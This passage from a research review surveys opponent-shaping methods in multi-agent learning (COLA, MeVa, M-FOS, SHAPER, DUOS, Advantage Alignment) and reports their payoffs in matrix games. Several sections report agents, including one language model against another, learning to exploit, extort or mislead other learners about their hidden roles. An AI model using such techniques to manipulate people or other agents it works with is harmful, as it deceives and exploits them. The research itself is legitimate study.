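COLA does best where the orders of LOLA diverge. Where they converge, using higher orders of LOLA is more accurate. In the prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 0.03, even plain LOLA, with an error of 0.002, is far more consistent than COLA. At a rate of 1, COLA's remaining error of 1.06 is spread over ten numbers, five for each agent. The typical error in each log-odds is about 0.3, enough to move a probability from 50% to 58% in a single update. COLA's agents therefore predict each other's updates only roughly in the prisoner's dilemma, the game that matters most for cooperation.

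Their results in play varied:

- In matching pennies at high look-ahead rates, LOLA mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at low rates. Update rules that were more consistent also tended to produce less erratic learning.
- In the Ultimatum game, player 1 proposes to split $10 either five–five or eight–two, and player 2 can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. At a high rate, only COLA reliably reached the equal split. At low rates every method reached the unequal one.
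- In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 100. COLA's drivers swerved at high rates, but so did drivers using competitive gradient descent, exact LOLA or higher-order LOLA.
- In the prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy relative of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff. Competitive gradient descent learned mutual defection.

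Some of these results are weak evidence for the value of consistency. Plain LOLA finds a cleaner tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, although each LOLA agent is wrong about the other. In Chicken, fourth-order LOLA swerved even though the inconsistency of its update rules ran into the thousands. In the Ultimatum game, both splits total $10, so the equal split only moves money from player 1 to player 2. Player 1 gets $5 instead of $8 and has no reason to want both sides to be consistent.

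COLA's clearest benefit is that it tolerates larger look-ahead rates. This is useful because shaping in these games was often too weak to matter at small rates.

### Later tests

Few researchers have tested COLA since. In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) tested their own implementation on the Logistic Game, in which each player controls one number. The game has two stable fixed points. Both players prefer the same one, but neither can reach it from the worse one by acting alone. Naive learners end up at whichever point is nearer. COLA reached the better point from more starting positions than LOLA, but overshot it as the look-ahead rate rose, much as the consistent riders do on the tandem. Third-order LOLA did significantly worse than second-order LOLA, so Cooijmans and colleagues did not try higher orders.

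They also point out an inconsistency that remains in COLA. Agent 1 evaluates its loss at θ₁ and θ₂ + f₂, as if only agent 2 were about to move. They state a stricter condition, in which each agent evaluates its loss after both have moved. Solving that condition for the Tandem game at α = 1 gives an average loss of about 1.39, compared with 2 for the ordinary consistent rule and 0 at the stable fixed points. Ignoring one's own next step therefore explains some of the overshoot, but not most of it.

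Their own method, MeVa, looks further ahead. It learns a value V for every pair of policies, equal to today's payoff plus a discounted value of the policies that learning will produce next:

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), where x′ = x + α∇V(x).

Here x stands for both policies, f for the payoffs, and γ for the weight on the future. Each agent's update follows the slope of its own V, and V is defined on the assumption that the agents will update this way, so the method is consistent over many steps. With γ above 0.9, both players reached the better point of the Logistic Game from every starting position that Cooijmans and colleagues tried.

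In the prisoner's dilemma, two MeVa agents earned −1.05 per round, about the same as two LOLA agents at −1.04. Against a naive learner, MeVa earned −0.55, far more than LOLA's −1.36. When MeVa played LOLA, MeVa earned −1.15 and LOLA earned −1.03. In these mixed pairings, MeVa learned its values while observing how that particular opponent changed, so it no longer assumed a partner like itself. Like LOLA, MeVa can move away from the original game's equilibria, and Cooijmans and colleagues consider MeVa hard to scale to neural network policies.

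Recent work has moved away from consistency. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between shaping methods in five games but did not include COLA. They object that COLA must fit its rules to each game separately and needs to know the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule.

### What the equations take for granted

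The consistency equations contain both agents' losses, both policies and the look-ahead rate, so an agent must know all of these to solve them. If it has any of them wrong, the resulting pair of rules will be consistent with each other but solve the wrong game. The equations rule out only mistakes about the bottom level, because they don't have one.

The partner must also use the matching rule. When a consistent rider meets a naive one at α = 0.1, the total s settles at about 1.07. From then on, the consistent rider pushes forwards by 0.014 per update and the naive rider gives way by the same amount. A LOLA rider, which models the naive rider correctly, pushes forwards by 0.024 per update in the same position. The consistent rider therefore gains only about 60% as fast as an agent at the right finite depth.

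A partner may also have a reason to abandon the matching rule. At α = 1, suppose rider 2 uses the consistent rule 1 − s/2 and rider 1 moves forwards by 0.1 at every update. The total settles at 2.2, and rider 2 then moves back by 0.1 at every update. Rider 1's loss falls by 0.2 each time, without limit, and rider 2's rises by as much. Two consistent agents each take the right gradient step against the other's rule, but another rule can still give an agent a lower loss, so consistency is a weaker condition than equilibrium between learning rules.

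Requiring the models to agree settles only how deep the modelling should go. An agent must still observe its partner to find out whether the partner is a consistent, naive or stubborn learner, and identifying a learner from its moves is as hard as before.

### Firms with consistent conjectures

Economists had a similar idea four decades earlier, when they asked what a firm should expect its rival to do. In a conjectural variations model, each firm has a conjecture about how the other's output will respond to its own. Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, required these conjectures to be right. As Dixon loosely states the condition, the responses that firms conjecture must equal the responses that firms with those conjectures would make.

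Suppose two firms have no costs and sell the same product at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are their outputs. Firm 1 believes that each extra unit it makes will change x₂ by r. Its profit is then highest at

x₁ = (12 − x₂)/(2 + r).

So firm 1's actual response to an extra unit from firm 2 is −1/(2 + r). If both firms hold the same conjecture, it is consistent when r = −1/(2 + r), which gives (r + 1)² = 0 and r = −1. Each firm then believes that its rival will offset any change it makes in output. Neither expects to raise the price by producing less, so both keep expanding until the price reaches zero.

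The firms can also approach this conjecture one level at a time. At level 0 each firm expects no response, at level 1 it expects the response of a level-0 firm, and so on.

| Level of both firms | Conjecture r | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | −1/2 | 11.5 |
| 2 | −2/3 | 8.8 |
| 3 | −3/4 | 7.1 |
| No limit | −1 | 0 |

Each further level brings the firms' models closer to agreement and lowers both firms' profits. Yet either firm has good reason to move to level 1 on its own. If firm 1 is at level 1 and firm 2 at level 0, firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. Firm 2 can then raise its profit to 11.5 by moving to level 1 as well. Like the bidders in the negotiation simulations, the firms compete away the gains each would get from deeper modelling, and here their customers benefit.

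Researchers in this literature found before COLA that consistent conjectures may not exist, and that there may be more than one set to choose from. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues, 2023) shows that they may not exist even in games with quadratic costs and straight-line conjectures. When each player controls a single number, updating the conjectures in turn has two fixed points. Typically one attracts nearby conjectures and the other repels them, which gives at least a practical reason to expect the one that attracts. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) adds that two firms with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent conjectures of a simple form.

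A looser definition can have the opposite problem of ruling nothing out. Bresnahan later generalised the condition, but *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies the generalised version, so knowing that the firms' models agree doesn't help predict what they will do.

Agents can arrive at consistent conjectures without solving equations. Dixon and Somma (2003) show that a population of firms with bounded rationality can evolve towards them. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) applies the concept to people and machines that adjust to each other in repeated play, and Calderone and colleagues report that it describes such adaptation well. In these cases experience replaces unlimited calculation, at least in games simple enough for a straight line to describe each side's response.

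### Wrong models that stop changing

Two agents' models can also stop changing while both remain wrong. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for players whose models may not include the truth. Each player's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the ones that best fit the data among those it considers possible. The paper measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual outcomes. The data depend on how everyone plays, so a change of strategy can change which wrong belief fits best.

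In one such equilibrium, an agent might play matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads 90% of the time after winning a round and 30% after losing one. The agent wins when the coins match, but its model allows only a single fixed frequency of heads. If the agent always shows heads, the opponent shows heads 56% of the time, so the agent estimates 56% and its best reply is to keep showing heads. If it always showed tails, it would see 75% heads and switch. It therefore settles on heads and wins 56% of rounds, and more data only make it more confident in that estimate. An agent whose model allowed for the previous result would show heads after the opponent wins and tails after the opponent loses, and would win 75% of rounds.

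Learning could plausibly end in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey, reports that many processes in which agents learn with wrong models have stable outcomes that are Berk-Nash equilibria or a stricter version of them. If the players' models include the truth and their beliefs are correct, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

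This avoids the regress and requires far less than COLA does. An agent needs only a set of models and a record of outcomes, not access to the other agent's payoffs or parameters. But the agent may settle permanently on a poor model. Adding deeper models helps only if one of them fits the data better than the shallow ones do, and in the matching pennies example a model with a one-round memory would be enough.

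### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the grain-of-truth condition for accurate prediction to a wider set of hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including the other agents, and treats its own policy as separate. The paper's embedded agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent together, so they predict their own future actions as well as what they will observe. With a grain of truth, both kinds of prediction become accurate.

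This again requires the set of universes to include agents who reason about the same set. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists and offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracles described earlier. The predictor initially assigns some probability to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. An agent consults it instead of simulating the other agent. The predictor is a fixed point, like a consistent pair of update rules, but it covers every kind of agent that a program can describe, and the agents needn't know one another's payoffs or learning rules in advance.

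An agent that predicts itself can also draw conclusions about the other agent from its own choices. Two agents built from the same program probably behave alike, so an embedded agent that finds itself about to cooperate has evidence that the other will too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, let p be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating then yields −3 + 2p on average and defecting yields −2p, so cooperation looks better if p is above three-quarters.

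This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. Since neither agent's choice causes the other's, the theory recommends defection whatever p is. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents of this kind. Deeper opponent models would not settle the disagreement, because both theories can start from the same accurate prediction.

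Meulemans and colleagues regard reasoning through k levels as extra computation that can bring an imperfect predictor closer to ideal Bayesian inference, but that an ideal predictor doesn't need. They see a neural network trained on records of interacting agents as a practical counterpart to the ideal predictor. The network predicts without working through any levels, though explicit reasoning may still improve its predictions when they are uncertain.

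The agents are guaranteed to converge to nearly the best response to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to one another, but not to reach perfect mutual knowledge. As with Kalai and Lehrer's players, those beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise. The agents' beliefs about similarity match the true similarities only under further conditions.

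## Can an agent influence a learner without modelling its learning rule?

An agent can also learn by trial and error how another agent reacts, much as a dog trainer discovers which rewards work without a theory of how dogs learn. Such an agent doesn't use an equation for the other's learning rule, so it can't use the wrong one, and it doesn't have to choose a modelling depth. But it needs practice, and it can only practise on the learners available to it.

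### Practising on whole courses of learning

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced the method on which several later ones build, known as M-FOS. It has two parts. An inner policy plays the game, and an outer learner, usually a small neural network, chooses a new inner policy after every episode. The outer learner tries to maximise the total payoff over the opponent's whole course of learning, so it can accept a poor result now if the opponent learns something useful from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, training goes as follows:

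1. The agent and its opponent both start with random policies.
2. They play one episode. (Lu and colleagues calculate the average payoffs exactly instead of sampling moves.)
3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule. The outer learner sees both policies, ten numbers in all, and chooses the agent's next policy.
4. The game starts afresh, but the opponent keeps what it has learned. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 100 times.
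5. The outer learner adds up the agent's payoffs and adjusts its own weights to make high totals more likely. Then a new opponent with a random policy takes the old one's place.

With R₁ for agent 1's payoff in an episode, and θ₁ᵗ and θ₂ᵗ for the two policies in episode t, the outer learner maximises the average of

R₁(θ₁⁰, θ₂⁰) + R₁(θ₁¹, θ₂¹) + … + R₁(θ₁ᵀ, θ₂ᵀ).

The opponent's learning rule determines how θ₂ changes from one term to the next, but the outer learner doesn't need a formula for that rule or differentiate through it. It also looks about 100 learning steps ahead instead of one.

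Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.51 per round and its opponent −2.14. LOLA scored only −1.30 against the same opponent, although it had access to the opponent's exact learning rule. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between plain defection and a policy that still made cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, but its gradient steps never took it to the best reply in time.

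M-FOS also exploited LOLA, which second-order LOLA could not do, earning −0.73 while LOLA earned −2.09. This supports Foerster and colleagues' expectation that a wider search would find a way to exploit LOLA. The search was difficult, however. Lu and colleagues trained the outer learner in two ways, and only the genetic algorithm found this strategy. The other, a standard reinforcement learning method, earned −1.03 while LOLA earned −1.02.

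LOLA beat M-FOS in Chicken, scoring 0.87 to −0.94, because it was already driving straight after one update. When M-FOS could choose its first policy instead of starting with a random one, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

### One language model shaping another

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified M-FOS into SHAPER, which merges the inner and outer parts into one network whose memory carries over between episodes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models by putting that memory into the prompt. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, and each move was a single token.

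In each trial, the two models played five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent saw only the last round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of outcomes in the trial so far and updated its weights only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff. The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts hare is guaranteed a smaller reward.

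| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected, probably because a learner that has nearly stopped defecting gets few chances to discover that defecting would earn it more reward. In the Stag Hunt, shaping helped both players, since 90% of naive learner pairs had settled on hare.

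These scores are for pairs that had trained together, so they don't show how a shaper would do against a learner it hadn't trained with. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the opponent by choosing action labels that made it cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time at the start. The shapers earned at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma in all three cases, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent.

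### The price in interactions

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of training. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS for their tournament, using its original batch sizes, it trained against about 4.2 million new naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, each of which took 100 learning steps.

In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) replaced M-FOS's neural networks with lookup tables, which made the method simple enough to analyse, and proved an upper limit on the experience it needs. The limit grows exponentially with the number of agents and the size of the game. In matching pennies, each extra round of history the agent considers multiplies the number of possible histories by four and the limit by 16. Training times for histories of two, three and four rounds were consistent with this. Neural networks can generalise between similar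 histories, so they may need much less experience, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Free computation would supply this practice if the agent could simulate its opponent. With real opponents, interactions are scarce. A firm can't restart a rival's learning a million times to see what the rival would have learned from different prices. The firm can simulate a rival, but it has to choose a learning rule for the simulation, and its shaper will learn to steer that rule. If the real rival learns differently, the shaper is misspecified in much the same way as LOLA, even though the assumption isn't written as an equation in the shaper.

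M-FOS's results against LOLA suggest that its training opponents matter a lot. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS exploited LOLA after training against it. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS had trained only against naive learners before it faced a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy from moves. M-FOS scored 1.66 and LOLA 1.53, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 3. M-FOS's large advantage had almost disappeared, though the payoffs and the version of LOLA also differed between the two tests.

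### Cheaper rules that keep an assumption

Advantage Alignment needs neither millions of practice opponents nor LOLA's derivatives through an imagined learning step. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) derives it from the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage A₁ is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

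A₁ + βγ × P × A₂

instead, where A₂ is the action's advantage for the other player and P is the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. The number β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent has been doing well, with P = 2, the total is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If it has been doing badly, with P = −2, the total is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so it becomes less likely to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy closely resembles tit-for-tat.

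The rule takes little enough computation to use on large problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models to try to make them cooperate while resisting exploitation. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used it in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, where it produced more total wealth than ordinary reinforcement learning. The original simulation was not a social dilemma, so they first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective.

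But the rule's derivation still assumes that the other player's choices follow the values of its actions, and the agent has to estimate those values. The prisoner's dilemma result may also be fragile. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method because no code for that experiment was available, and none of their six runs reproduced the result.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, keep an explicit assumption about learning but apply it to something much smaller than a policy. In their games, each player has a hidden role and the others try to work it out. An observer's belief is just a probability for each role, which may be two or three numbers instead of thousands of network weights. The method assumes that observers update these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

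new belief in a role ∝ old belief × probability of the observed move in that role.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent is a spy. The agent then makes a move that spies make 30% of the time and loyal players 60% of the time. The observer's belief falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.36), or 25%. The agent predicts such changes k moves ahead and adjusts its policy to lead the observer towards beliefs that should increase the agent's reward. Depending on the game, this can mean hiding its role or revealing it.

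The agent may be wrong about what an observer has seen, and so about how likely each move looks to that observer. If the logarithms of these probabilities are wrong by at most ε at each move, Sane and colleagues prove that the predicted belief can be wrong by up to

2kε

after k moves, adding up the errors over all the roles. The limit on the error in the agent's learning step grows even faster, with a term proportional to k².

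Their experiments partly support this. In Rescue-the-General, a visually complex six-player game, the win rate was 10% without shaping, 21% when the agent looked three moves ahead and 7% when it looked five ahead. The 21% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance. In Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage three loyal players' missions, the win rate was 34% without shaping, 36% at one move ahead and 42% at three. When the agent also estimated each observer's viewpoint separately, it won 56% of games looking one move ahead and 51% looking three ahead. A better model of what the observers saw therefore seems to have helped more than a longer look-ahead. All these scores are against opponents that had trained alongside the agent, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether the method would work against others.

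### Learners not met in training

Lee and colleagues tested their own method, DUOS, on unfamiliar opponents. DUOS learns a rule for updating the agent's policy, whereas M-FOS learns which policy to play next. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes as input the agent's record of how often each situation arose, what the opponent did in it and what the agent earned, then changes the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. DUOS is never given the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule. The network stays fixed after training, and the agent starts every encounter with a random policy.

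In the first stage of training, DUOS spent 40% of its practice with copies of itself, 40% with naive learners and 20% with players who almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Lee and colleagues then trained new opponents to exploit DUOS, added them to its practice opponents and continued training it. They did this six times. In matching pennies, this reduced the amount a newly trained exploiter could gain per round from 0.38 to 0.14. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made no clear difference.

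Each pair in the prisoner's dilemma tournament played 50 matches. In each round, players received 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and the other player 0. The versions of LOLA and POLA in the table estimate their opponent's policy from its moves.

| Opponent | DUOS earned | Opponent earned |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
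| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |

DUOS did best against the kinds of opponent it had trained with. The naive learner learned 2.5 times as fast as any it had trained with, but this did not visibly hurt DUOS. M-FOS, which had trained against learners of exactly that speed, earned slightly less against it, at 3.88. So training against varied opponents can prepare an agent for a learning rate it has not seen, whereas LOLA has to assume a learning rate.

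DUOS did worse against the shapers. It lost to six of its eight opponents, including all those in the lower four rows of the table. It still had the highest average score in the tournament, even with the games against the naive learner excluded, because the other methods also did poorly against unfamiliar shapers.

To check that DUOS was steering the naive learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds in the last match, compared with 92.9% in the original games. The changes in DUOS's policy during the original games must therefore have taught it to cooperate.

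The learned rule transferred less well to other games. In Chicken, where a crash earns 0, the rule from the prisoner's dilemma earned 0.11 per round against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER, because neither side gave way. A DUOS rule trained in Chicken did give way and earned 0.98 against M-FOS, but this let M-FOS earn about 3.87. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule that could only take an ordinary learning step in full, shrink it or reverse it. Training settled on the full step, so the agent learned like any naive learner and did no shaping.

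### When two shapers meet

Two M-FOS agents can train against each other without an infinite regress, since each outer learner only needs to see how its choices affect its payoff. But this training is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained each agent against naive learners, which are also LOLA's bottom level, and gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The two agents learned to play roughly tit-for-tat and earned −1.01 per round, almost the full reward for cooperation.

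The schedule makes a large difference. In Lee and colleagues' tests, M-FOS agents trained only on naive learners had the second-lowest score of nine methods when they met copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs trained with the schedule earned 2.99, close to the 3 that mutual cooperation earns. In the Coin Game, however, only one of three runs with the schedule reached the target Lee and colleagues had set from the original results. Different kinds of shaper can also score badly against each other. When M-FOS met SHAPER in Chicken, they earned 0.06 and 0.26 per round, although each would have earned 3 if both had swerved.

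In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to cooperate with each other without designated naive learners or a schedule. The agents are networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and can adapt to an opponent within the game without changing their weights. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies drawn at random.

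Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against the random fixed policies learned to recognise its opponent and find a good reply within a single game. When they froze this agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort the first, exploiting its readiness to adapt so that it cooperated more than was fair. Finally, they trained two such extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

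Without the random fixed policies as opponents, the learning agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they were told at the start of each game which fixed policy they faced, or that they faced another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to infer what kind of opponent it faces during the game, so it has less reason to learn to adapt, and its opponent has less opportunity to shape it.
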